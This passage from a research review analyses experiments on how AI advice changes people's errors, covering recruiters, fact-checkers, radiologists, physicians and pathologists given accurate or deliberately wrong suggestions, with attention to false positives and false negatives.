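Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters did better with the worse of the two imperfect AIs, but the evidence is weak. The gap in correct decisions is one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The difference approaches significance (p = 0.05 or 0.06) only on a ten-point scale that also rewards confidence in right answers and penalises confidence in wrong ones.

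The AI also probably didn't make recruiters less attentive. Recruiters with the 85% accurate AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI. Those with the 75% accurate AI spent 50% longer, perhaps because they were trying to work out which recommendations were wrong. For that group, advice increased the time spent, which the theory allows when a machine's reading makes a case worth examining. The number of clicks hardly changed.

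Recruiters lost more accuracy by rejecting correct advice than by following wrong advice. Those given the 85% AI were right 74% of the time, whereas following it every time would have made them right about 85% of the time. By a calculation from the published figures, they rejected correct advice in roughly 18% of cases and followed wrong advice in roughly 7%. Recruiters with the perfect AI wrongly overrode 15% of its recommendations. Dell'Acqua estimates that following the AI more often lowered people's scores on the ten-point scale, but the estimate assumes that the two imperfect AIs affected accuracy only through how often people followed them. The two AIs also gave different advice, which could also have affected accuracy.

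The gain from the 75%-accurate AI came mainly from recruiters who described themselves as experienced. These recruiters gained less than novices from the perfect AI, perhaps because they tend to rely on their own judgment, though the estimates for the two groups overlap. Dell'Acqua reports accuracy but doesn't separate false positives (interviewing a weak candidate) from false negatives (turning down a strong one), so his results can't show whether AI advice changed the balance between them.

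### Fact-checkers who searched less and did better

In a much larger experiment, effort fell slightly while accuracy rose. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, paid people online to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. A false positive meant judging a false statement to be true. Participants could click a link to a Google search. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o without internet access, and the researchers calibrated its output so that, for example, about 70% of the statements it rated 70% likely to be true were true. In the main comparison, 2,000 people judged statements under five arrangements, including one that always showed the AI's probability and one that never showed it.

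Showing people the AI's probability cut their average time per statement from 48.3 to 44.6 seconds. They clicked the search link for 37.2% of statements instead of 41.8%, and reported using an outside source for 63.0% instead of 69.4%. Yet their accuracy rose from 68.9% to 72.3%. They mostly saved effort where the AI was confident, spending 7 seconds less on statements it rated above 75%. On statements it rated between 25% and 75%, they spent only about 1 second less, which could be due to chance.

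These effects come from comparing the same people under different arrangements. When only each person's first arrangement is counted, the differences in searching are in the same direction but could be due to chance, and the difference in time disappears.

Agarwal and colleagues then estimate how much accuracy people lost by searching less and how much by giving the wrong weight to what they knew. When people searched less, the evidence they found for themselves would, on its own, have led to the right answer 0.1 percentage points less often, which is indistinguishable from zero. The loss was 2.7 points for statements that the AI rated very likely false.

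Misweighing the evidence reduced accuracy far more. People would have been right 2.2 percentage points more often if they had combined their own evidence perfectly with the AI's probability. Correcting their overconfidence in their own evidence would recover 1.7 of those points, while correcting their neglect of the AI would recover only 0.1. The overconfidence was clear in the first stage of the study, where 1,501 people always saw the AI's probability. Of the statements they marked as definitely false, 29% were true.

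The researchers did not plan this breakdown in advance, and it assumes that time, clicks and reported sources capture every way effort affects a person's evidence. If people looked at the screen for just as long but thought less, the calculation would probably count the resulting mistakes as misweighing, so the estimate for lost effort may be too low.

In the first stage, about 65.4% of the statements were true. On average, people called 69.6% of them true and were right 73.5% of the time. These averages imply that roughly 15% of all cases were false positives and 11% were false negatives. People therefore accepted about 44% of the false statements and rejected about 17% of the true ones. Since everyone in that stage had the AI, these figures can't show whether it changed the balance between the two kinds of error.

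Agarwal and colleagues found that people gave too little weight to the AI's confident predictions. If the AI gives a statement probability x of being true, it will be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. When x was 0.5, people were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for the AI alone. When x was below 0.33 or above 0.69, people were right less often than the AI would have been alone. The best policy, according to Agarwal and colleagues, is therefore to automate those cases and give people the rest.

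| Arrangement | Correct |
|---|---|
| People decide everything, without AI | 68.9% |
| People decide everything, seeing the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without AI | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest seeing its probability | 74.9% |

Dividing up the cases accounts for nearly all of the gain. Showing people the AI's probability for the uncertain cases adds 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. These cut-offs treat false positives and false negatives as equally bad.

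Unlike Dell'Acqua, Agarwal and colleagues found no benefit in making the AI less precise. Accuracy rose with the AI's confidence in its prediction. People put in less effort when the AI was more confident, but the drop was too small to cancel the gain in accuracy. Showing the probability as one of three levels, like a traffic light, worked about as well as showing the exact figure.

Newer models leave people with less to contribute. In their 2026 update, the researchers replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, which was right 86.4% of the time with web search. They predict that the best policy would now leave 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5%, and would be 0.4 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone. If people decided every case after seeing the AI's probability, accuracy would be 83.0%, lower than the AI's accuracy alone. These predictions assume that people would respond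 to GPT-5.6 Sol's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's in 2024.

### When disagreeing takes more work

Advice can also change how much effort people put into checking by making one answer more work than the other. Many review systems do this unintentionally, because accepting a suggestion takes one click and rejecting it means filling in a form. Beck and colleagues tested the effect in their experiment on emissions figures. Each participant saw ten tables, each with a figure "according to the AI", and marked the figure as correct or incorrect. If "correct" counts as the positive answer, accepting a wrong figure (undercorrection) is a false positive and rejecting a right one (overcorrection) is a false negative.

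The researchers varied three things independently in a 2×2×2 design, which created eight groups. Half the participants had to type in the right value whenever they marked a figure as incorrect. Half saw three correct suggestions at the start, while the others saw three wrong ones. Half could win a bonus for accuracy. Only the last seven tables counted towards the results, and four of those came with a wrong figure.

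People who had to type the right value made fewer corrections, so they left more wrong figures alone and changed fewer right ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others. With four wrong figures and three right ones, a two-point rise in accuracy requires the share of right figures changed to fall by nearly 5 points, plus another 1⅓ points for every point that the share of wrong figures left alone rises. A regression that adjusted for personal characteristics and time spent found no difference in accuracy. The typing requirement therefore shifted errors towards false positives with no loss of accuracy. The paper's abstract describes this result as reduced engagement, which readers could easily take to mean that people did worse.

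Beck and colleagues suggest that people who were unsure marked the AI's answer correct to avoid the work of typing a correction. But having to type the right value might also have made some people check more. They would have had to look for it in the table, and may have discovered that the AI had it right. Both explanations predict fewer corrections, so a count of corrections can't distinguish them.

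As in the earlier examples, the effect on accuracy depends on the base rate. The AI was wrong in more than half of the cases that counted, and the same shift would raise accuracy more if fewer of its suggestions were wrong.

Seeing three wrong suggestions at the start did not meaningfully change how people treated the later ones. This result is in tension with Dietvorst and colleagues' finding that people lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it err. But Beck's participants got no feedback, so some may not have noticed that the early suggestions were wrong.

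The bonus made no meaningful difference either. It was worth £0.75 on top of a payment of £1.95 and went only to the most accurate tenth, so many people may have thought it out of reach. The task may also have been too hard for extra effort to help. By contrast, in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), paying participants for accuracy made them more likely to override AI advice, and they gave more correct answers as a result. In one of the studies, they also asked for the advice much less often. But payment did not restore their willingness to admit ignorance to its level without AI.

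Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the 2,784 participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with a less favourable view corrected more suggestions. They made fewer false positives and more false negatives, and were more accurate overall. The paper treats scepticism as an advantage, but most of the scored suggestions were wrong, which favoured sceptics. With a better AI, scepticism would lead to more needless changes and could lower accuracy. The researchers measured attitudes but did not vary them, so something else about the sceptics may explain their results.

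The experiment can't show whether AI suggestions make people work less, because no group did the task without them. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, imitating errors that language models had made on similar tables. This let them control the type and position of each error, but real errors would be rarer and less evenly spread. Ten tables may also be too few for the burden of typing corrections to have its full effect.

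### What time and clicks leave out

Beck and colleagues timed every screen. People spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 on right ones, and they also spent 55 seconds whether their final answer was right or wrong. Total time was almost uncorrelated with accuracy. In the regression, however, slower people were more accurate and caught more of the AI's errors. They also made more needless changes. These results are hard to interpret because a slow response can come from careful checking or from confusion, and total time doesn't distinguish between them.

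AI suggestions can change people's answers without changing how long the work takes, so timings alone can miss their influence. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), people labelled texts on subjective questions, some of them with suggestions from a language model. Reviewing suggestions took no less time than working without them, but people often adopted the suggestions, and their labels moved towards the model's.

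People can work faster without checking less. *HANSEL* (2026) tested a tool that shows people interactive evidence for answers that a web-browsing AI agent has found. With the tool, people confirmed answers faster and reported less effort. The time comparison covers only trials in which they reached the right answer, so it leaves out quick wrong answers. *U-Lens* (2026) tested a tool that helps people decide which parts of a long answer from a language model to check. It cut the average time for the whole task from 28.8 to 22.3 minutes. Participants rated the work as less demanding, and one said it was easier to find what needed checking. Shorter times can mean either that a tool made evidence easier to find or that it persuaded people to skip looking for it.

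Counting actions can also mismeasure effort, since one long query may take as much thought as three short ones. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to research products using a conventional search engine or one based on a language model. Those using the language model finished sooner and made fewer queries, but their queries were more complex.

Self-reports capture some of what timings miss. In *Beyond AI* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), people judged the credibility of social media posts with help from a language model. They became more sceptical and stayed cautious after the help ended. They also reported more reflection, and an analysis of their written reasoning suggested that it had improved. This is evidence against the idea that AI help always makes people think less. But feeling more reflective is not evidence of better judgment, and if "credible"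 counts as a positive, greater scepticism alone would replace some false positives with false negatives.

In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, teams tried to reproduce published social science findings and looked for mistakes in the computer code. Teams with AI assistance reproduced 91% of results and human-only teams 94%, but the human-only teams found significantly more major coding errors. The assisted teams therefore had more false negatives, meaning major errors they missed. They might have read less of the code, or read it with the AI's account in mind, and the results alone may not show which.

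To separate these possibilities, a study must record whether the reviewer reached the evidence that exposes an error. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) has such a record, though its reviewers are AI models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked drafts by a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, and could look up the source of any line. The instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and a missed error as 10 hours. Checking a whole draft took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error (27 minutes out of 600). In 96% of reviews, the model made either no lookups or all nine. It switched from none to nine somewhere between stated error rates of 2% and 5%, close to the break-even point.

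That is the all-or-nothing choice in Dell'Acqua's model. The reviewer missed errors here because it didn't look up the figures. In all 20 cases where a lookup exposed the wrong figure, the reviewer fixed it. People correct errors less reliably, even with the evidence in front of them. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, the table and the rules for reading it were on the same screen as the suggestion. Participants corrected 82% of figures with mistyped digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% when spotting the error required understanding a rule.

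## Experiments that give people deliberately wrong or biased advice

Beck and colleagues knew which errors people had missed because they had written the errors themselves. A *planted error* is a wrong suggestion that experimenters insert on purpose to see whether people catch it. Outside the laboratory, machines tend to go wrong on hard cases, so when a person and a machine make the same mistake, the person may have followed the machine, or the same feature of the case may have misled both. Experimenters can rule out the second explanation by choosing at random which cases get a wrong suggestion. If people then make that mistake more often, the suggestion must be the cause.

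Experimenters can also choose which type of error to plant. If all the planted errors label negative cases as positive, people who follow the machine's advice will make more false positives but not more false negatives.

The measured effect of wrong advice depends on what it is compared with. Suppose people get 70% of cases right alone, 85% with right advice and 50% with wrong advice. Wrong advice lowers their accuracy by 20 points compared with working alone. But a study that compares wrong advice only with right advice will report a gap of 35 points, which includes the 15 points that right advice adds. Two of the most striking results in this field are gaps between right and wrong advice.

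### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale on which higher categories broadly mean a stronger suspicion of cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which served as training, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

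| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These rows compare different mammograms, so they aren't before-and-after results. Nobody in the study read without AI, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging. The 60-point gap among inexperienced radiologists therefore combines the help from correct advice with the harm from wrong advice, and we can't tell from it how many of the 12 mammograms they would have misjudged alone.

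Over all 40 mammograms, the inexperienced radiologists were right about 62% of the time and the very experienced about 71% (calculated from the published averages). Copying every suggestion would have given 70%. The inexperienced group did worse than that because they also gave wrong answers on a fifth of the mammograms where the suggestion was right.

When a positive result means suspected cancer, a suggested category that is too high pushes the radiologist towards a false positive. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow such suggestions. They scored 4.0 on the study's measure of bias, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced radiologists and 1.2 for very experienced ones. But a rating that is too high becomes a false positive only if it crosses the radiologist's threshold for calling the woman back, so some of the wrong ratings in the table would not have affected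 her care.

Subtler errors also mislead people. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 experiment led by Filippo Pesapane, in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms. Without telling them, the researchers moved 30% of a real model's recommendations by one category, which made them wrong but still plausible. When the radiologists saw the AI's recommendation first, they followed the wrong ones in 36% of cases. When they made their own reading first, they abandoned a correct reading for the AI's wrong one in 34% of cases. These rates don't separate false positives from false negatives.

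The radiologists then read the mammograms again with heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the model. Both rates roughly halved, to 18% and 17%. Familiarity may account for some of the improvement, because the heatmaps always came last, on mammograms the radiologists had already read twice. Planting the errors may also have exaggerated the heatmaps' benefit. The researchers changed the model's recommendation, and if the heatmap still showed what had influenced the original one, it would have contradicted the change. When a model makes a mistake of its own, the heatmap may well support it.

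In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) describe the wider evidence on explanations as mixed. The studies they cite include one by Jabbour and colleagues. Some found that explanations reduce over-reliance on AI, while others found that explanations make no difference or increase it.

### Wrong diagnoses for doctors with AI training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of whether doctors trained in AI catch a language model's errors. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with their usual reference sources, but didn't have to. Half the physicians got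 the recommendations unaltered. The other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

Three other physicians scored the reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. They graded the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Participants put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

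The trial shows that wrong advice is worse than right advice. Because both groups had AI, it can't show whether either did better or worse than physicians working alone. It also can't show whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it.

The flawed group received wrong advice on only three of its six cases. If its physicians matched the error-free group on the other three, the whole difference between the groups came from the cases with wrong advice. In those cases, the physicians would still have put the right diagnosis first roughly 60% of the time, far below the error-free group's 90% but often enough to show that they didn't follow the advice blindly.

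Errors in open-ended diagnosis are hard to separate into false positives and false negatives, because a doctor who diagnoses the wrong disease also misses the one the patient has.

Wrong advice may affect doctors' decisions about patient care more than their reading of images. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), radiology residents assessed breast images alongside risk estimates from a language model, some of them wrong. The wrong estimates didn't significantly reduce the accuracy of the residents' BI-RADS categories, but they significantly worsened decisions about what to do next. Even when residents had chosen the right category, they changed the woman's management to follow the wrong estimate in 19.4% of cases. They chose the wrong category but the right management in only 4.3%.

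Inattention does not explain well why a resident would read an image correctly and then act against her own reading. Her behaviour looks more like that of McLaughlin and Spiess's judge, who fears blame for defying a recommendation. But residents may simply have used the risk estimate where it seemed relevant, since it bears more directly on what to do next than on how to classify an image.

### Wrong labels that patients' outcomes contradict

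In the experiments described so far, people never learned whether they had been right. Feedback might weaken the influence of a false label. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with 223 people recruited online who said they were physicians. Each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified 30 as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. Participants decided whether to treat each patient and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because recovery rates were the same for both groups. The drug worked in the first experiment but had no effect in the second.

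| | Drug works | Drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Patients who recover with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recover without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| True effectiveness (0 to 100) | 50 | 0 |
| Judged effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Judged effectiveness, "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |

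Here, a positive decision means giving the drug. When the drug works, leaving a patient untreated is a false negative, and physicians did this to 44% of the "less sensitive" patients and 11% of the others. This difference amounted to about ten extra untreated patients and about five fewer recoveries per physician. When the drug does nothing, every treatment is a false positive, and the "highly sensitive" patients got far more of these. Whether the errors were false negatives or false positives therefore depended on whether the drug worked, which the labels didn't indicate.

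Neither experiment had a group without labels, so the results can't show whether the "highly sensitive" label made physicians treat more than they otherwise would or the "less sensitive" label made them treat less.

Vinas and colleagues conclude that physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted the AI, but the evidence about the labels themselves was weaker than this conclusion suggests. In the first experiment, a typical physician treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. With samples that small, two groups with the same true recovery rate will typically differ by about 14 percentage points by chance. A physician who initially trusted the labels could not have ruled out a real difference of 18.5 points, the size that physicians reported. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the system may have been reasonable for doctors who knew nothing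 else about the disease and had no reason to think the AI was unproven.

The evidence in the second experiment was much clearer. A typical physician treated about 35 patients and left 25 untreated, and about 70% recovered either way. Chance could plausibly produce a 12-point difference between the two recovery rates, or occasionally 25, but the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness at 57 out of 100 on average, which contradicted what they had seen. AI may have had little to do with that belief. People often credit a useless treatment when most patients recover anyway, and without a group that saw no labels, nobody can tell how much the labels added.

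Distrust of the AI seems to have offered little protection. In the first experiment, neither the physicians' general attitudes to AI nor their rating of this system's reliability significantly affected whom they treated. Vinas had earlier found the same pattern of treatment and belief among members of the public, so medical training doesn't seem to have helped much either, at least with an unfamiliar disease and no patient histories to consult.

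### After the advice stops

A biased machine repeats the same kind of error, so people can learn the pattern. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people keep making the machine's errors after they stop receiving its advice. Students and online volunteers looked at images of invented tissue samples made up of dark and light cells. For half the participants, a majority of dark cells meant that the patient had a disease, and for the rest, a majority of light cells did. Participants had to pass a practice round before starting.

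Some participants saw an AI label above each image. The label was always wrong for samples with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones, and right for all others. These samples are healthy under the first rule, so the AI's errors were false positives, but diseased under the second, so the errors were false negatives.

In the first experiment, with 169 students, those with the AI misclassified an average of 2.2 of ten such samples, and those without it misclassified 0.7. The next two experiments added a second phase that switched the AI off or on. The table shows the share of 40/60 samples that participants misclassified.

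| Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2: alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: alone, then AI | 7% | 37% |

The bias persisted after the AI's advice stopped, falling by about half in the second experiment and hardly at all in the third. Doing the task alone first did not protect participants, even though they had just got 93% of these samples right. Noticing the AI's mistakes did not protect them either, since 81% of participants in the third experiment said they had detected some.

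Participants also judged a few samples that were exactly half dark and half light, on which the AI had never given advice. Those who had worked with the AI classified more of these samples in line with its bias. In the third experiment they averaged 3.7 of five, against 2.7 for people who hadn't yet used it. They still correctly classified nearly all the samples with 30% dark cells.

In signal detection theory, a shifted threshold would produce this pattern. Under the first rule, the AI had in effect taught some participants to say "diseased" above a cut-off somewhere between 30% and 40% dark cells, instead of above 50%. Vicente and Matute also consider a more temporary effect, in which people who have been relying on a machine need time to start paying attention again. The drop in the second experiment fits that explanation better than the near-constant rate in the third does.

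It is unclear how long the bias lasts. Vicente and Matute write about long-term influence, but the second phase immediately followed the first and lasted 25 or 40 images. Participants got no feedback that might have corrected them. The wide spread of scores suggests that some followed the AI on nearly every 40/60 sample while others hardly ever did.

Comparing the two versions of the rule can show whether people copy one kind of error more readily than the other. For example, caution might make them quicker to accept a false alarm about disease than a false all-clear. In two of their 2026 experiments, Vicente and Matute used the same task to compare an AI that made false positives with one that made false negatives. Participants adopted both kinds of error, with no significant difference between them, though the clinic was imaginary and neither mistake could hurt anyone.

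In an experiment by Adam and colleagues, biased machine recommendations about mental health emergencies also strongly influenced both experts and non-experts, while people who received no advice made unbiased decisions. Vicente and Matute describe this experiment as a starting point for their own.

### How planted errors differ from real ones

The obvious objection to all these experiments is that their machines are wrong far too often. The error rate was 30% in both mammography experiments, 50% in the flawed half of the trial in Pakistan and 17% in the first tissue experiment. The rate matters because the change in accuracy from using advice is

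(1 − e) × gain from right advice − e × loss from wrong advice,

where e is the machine's error rate. Suppose right advice adds 4 percentage points and wrong advice costs 30. If the machine is wrong in 30% of cases, people lose about 6 points overall. If it is wrong in 5%, people who behave in precisely the same way gain about 2. A planted-error experiment can estimate the loss from wrong advice but has chosen e for itself, so its overall accuracy says little about any real system. The tissue experiments also left almost no room for a gain, because people working alone made hardly any mistakes on the samples that the AI got right.

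Experiments with a high error rate overstate how often wrong advice does damage, but they may understate the damage when it does. People may check a machine less when it is rarely wrong, as the recruiter does in Dell'Acqua's model. In the tissue experiments, participants followed the AI's errors more as the assisted phase went on. People might be even less careful with a real system that has been right for months than with one that has been right for ten images.

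Planted errors can also fall on cases that a real system would get right. Real errors cluster where the evidence is misleading, and people are already less accurate on those cases, so they have less accuracy to lose. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) used a commercial system's own errors, though they picked cases so that it was wrong far more often than usual. Ten experienced readers from the British screening programme read 60 cases without AI, and again six weeks later with it, deciding whether to recall each woman for more tests. On 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, which raised their false negative rate from 29% to 61%.

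For 14 healthy women whom the AI had wrongly flagged, however, the false-positive rate fell from 79% to 61%. The rate would have risen if readers had simply followed the AI. Most readers had wanted to recall these women anyway, which left little room for a rise but doesn't explain the fall.

Low suspicion scores from the AI may have reassured readers who had already noticed something worrying. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram with three AI marks, scoring 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without AI, but only two did with AI. Alternatively, readers may have become more reluctant to recall anyone by the second round. They always read with AI second, and a general reluctance to recall would produce both changes.

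The researchers suggest that manufacturers should set their systems to miss as few cancers as possible, because readers may dismiss false alarms. That is sensible if readers really do recognise false alarms. But if they had just become more reluctant to recall, the experiment doesn't show that extra false alarms would be harmless.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) also studied advice with real errors. Twenty-eight pathology staff, nearly all of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with predictions from a working AI model, which was accurate on about half the images. In each session, half the images had a ten-second limit.

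The AI improved the estimates. The average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. The second estimates were close to a weighted average of the person's first estimate (weight 0.55) and the AI's prediction (0.44). This pull towards a number already on the screen is called *anchoring*, but it isn't necessarily a mistake. Two independent estimates of similar quality deserve about equal weight. People also gave the AI a weight of 0.74 when its prediction was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. (Part of that difference would appear even without AI, because a second attempt tends to improve on a very bad first one.)

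The AI brought estimates closer to the truth on average, but its influence on yes-or-no decisions at a 25% cut-off did slightly more harm than good. Some genetic tests need a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. If "yes" means that the sample has enough, a false positive sends an inadequate sample for testing, and the test may then miss a mutation. In 67 of 560 assessments, a person who had started on the opposite side of this cut-off from the AI switched to the AI's side. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Rosbach and colleagues do not separate the 38 into false positives and false negatives. Some of the 38 would have happened without the AI, because people's estimates vary from one fortnight to the next. No group did the task twice unaided, so the study cannot show how many.

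Time pressure raised the weight staff gave the AI's advice from 0.41 to 0.48. It didn't make harmful switches more common; there were 19 in each condition. In those cases, estimates were off by an average of 28 points under time pressure and 19 without it, but with so few cases the difference could be chance. More experienced staff relied on the AI somewhat less, so they were less exposed to its errors but also got less of its help.

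Sánchez's review concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or weak designs and doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is. That is a fair assessment of the evidence on size, but experiments with planted errors are better suited to testing cause. They can test whether a wrong suggestion changes an answer, in which direction, and whether one group or screen design is more vulnerable than another. Pesapane's team likewise presents its results as evidence about the direction of the effect and whether it can be reduced, not as an estimate of how often it happens in screening.

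An experiment would need three features to show whether advice shifts people's errors towards false positives: wrong advice in both directions, a low rate of wrong advice, and a group that works without advice. The last of Vicente and Matute's 2026 experiments comes closest. It included both kinds of wrong advice and a group without advice. People with the AI made more mistakes than people without it, even after a warning that the AI could be wrong. But the AI was still wrong about one time in six, which is not rare, and people can do the task almost perfectly by themselves.

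## Experiments with language-model assistants giving their ordinary advice

When an assistant gives its ordinary advice, researchers can count the errors it corrects and the errors it causes in the same set of decisions, but they give up some control. The person and the model tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases, and a good model is wrong so rarely that a study may contain only a few dozen decisions in which it could have misled someone.

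### Corrections and reversals in one set of answers

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw answers from CORA, an assistant that searches clinical guidelines and a textbook and shows the passages it based each answer on. After judging whether each passage supported CORA's answer, they kept or changed their own. CORA ran on Llama 4 Scout, a model whose weights anyone can download, and the researchers did not alter its answers.

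Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and overturned 23 right ones. Of the 46, 37 improved and one got worse. The published counts are enough to work out how each change relates to CORA's answer:

| Physician's answer, before and after | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right, stayed right | 467 | 31 |
| Right, became wrong | 6 | 17 |
| Wrong, became right | 110 | 0 |
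| Wrong, stayed wrong | 61 | 44 |
| Total | 644 | 92 |

CORA was wrong on 12.5% of the questions, far less often than the machines in most planted-error experiments. On those questions, the physicians' accuracy fell from 52% to 34% (18.5 points). On the questions CORA answered correctly, it rose from 73% to 90% (16.1 points). The loss per question was slightly larger than the gain, but right advice was seven times as common, so overall accuracy rose by 11.8 points. If the physicians had responded the same way to a worse assistant, their overall accuracy would have fallen only if it was wrong on about 47% of questions or more.

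Two measures describe how well the physicians chose between CORA's answer and their own. *Relative AI reliance* is how often physicians switched to CORA's answer when they were first wrong and CORA was right, which they did in 110 of 171 cases (64.3%). *Relative self-reliance* is how often they kept their own answer when they were first right and CORA was wrong, which they did in 31 of 48 cases (64.6%). A physician who always copied CORA would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, and one who always ignored it would score the reverse.

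Neither measure is a false positive or false negative rate. As in the trial of AI-trained physicians, wrong answers don't divide clearly into those two kinds, so the study can't show a shift from one to the other.

The physicians lost more by rejecting good advice than by following bad advice, although the paper's title emphasises false reliance. Of their 128 wrong final answers, 61 came from turning down a correct suggestion and 17 from giving up a correct answer for CORA's wrong one. In another 44, physician and assistant were both wrong from the start. In the remaining six, physicians abandoned a correct answer although CORA agreed with it. Copying CORA every time would have produced 92 errors. Dell'Acqua's recruiters also lost more by rejecting correct advice than by following wrong advice.

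No group reconsidered the questions without advice, so some of the improvement might have come from thinking twice. That seems unlikely to explain much of it, because in the 44 cases where the physician's first answer and CORA's were both wrong, no physician found the right answer on the second attempt. However, a wrong suggestion may have discouraged them from looking.

The results may also overstate CORA's performance. Chanda and colleagues used only the 45.5% of questions in the original pool for which CORA's own software judged that the search had found enough evidence. An assistant in a clinic would also have to answer the other questions or decline to answer them.

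### What citations add

If a doctor sees only a score, all she can check is its track record. A citation lets her read the evidence herself, but it can also make an answer look better supported than it is. Chanda and colleagues compared cases in which the physician judged that at least one passage supported CORA's answer with cases in which she judged that none did.

| | Judged supported | Judged unsupported |
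|---|---|---|
| Right advice adopted (physician first wrong) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Wrong advice resisted (physician first right) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians followed CORA's advice much more often when they saw support for its answer, whether the answer was right or wrong. With apparent support, they followed 77% of right suggestions and 65% of wrong ones. Without it, they followed 34% and 8%. In signal detection terms, with following the advice counted as a "yes", the threshold c was −0.56 with apparent support and 0.91 without it. Physicians' ability to tell right suggestions from wrong ones, d′, was also lower with apparent support (0.34 against 0.99), but that comparison rests on only 23 decisions about wrong advice with apparent support and 25 without. The confidence interval for how often physicians resisted wrong advice with apparent support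 runs from 17% to 53%.

It was sensible to trust CORA's answers more when the passages supported them. Three physicians rated the passages for each of 192 questions. CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of the raters saw support for its answer, and 65.8% of the time when they did not. Among the disagreements in the table, CORA was right in 84% of the supported cases, so a physician who gave up a right answer for a supported wrong one may have used the evidence reasonably and been unlucky. CORA was also right in two thirds of the unsupported cases, so physicians who found no support were often too quick to dismiss its answer.

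It's also unclear whether the citations caused physicians to change their minds. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't vary citation quality at random. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so a physician already convinced by the answer might have read a vague passage as support for it. The researchers told physicians to judge support separately from correctness and repeated this above every rating, but they may not have kept the two separate. Some questions may also have been harder in a way that made wrong answers look plausible and left physicians unsure of their own.

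Chanda and colleagues argue that no passage could truly have supported a wrong answer, and that displaying citations made wrong answers look proven. This assumes that the exam's official answer was always right. If a few were out of date or ambiguous, a guideline could support an answer that the study counted as wrong. With only 15 reversals in the supported cell, a handful of such questions would affect the result. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would resolve much of this uncertainty by attaching good, irrelevant and contradictory passages at random to right and wrong answers.

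### Trials of GPT-4 with practising doctors

Unlike Chanda's study, the trials of GPT-4 have a separate comparison group. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 American physicians to work through difficult cases with either their usual reference sources alone or those sources plus GPT-4. The physicians had an hour for up to six cases, each a written description of a real patient. For every case, they listed three possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps. Graders who did not know which group each physician was in scored the whole answer.

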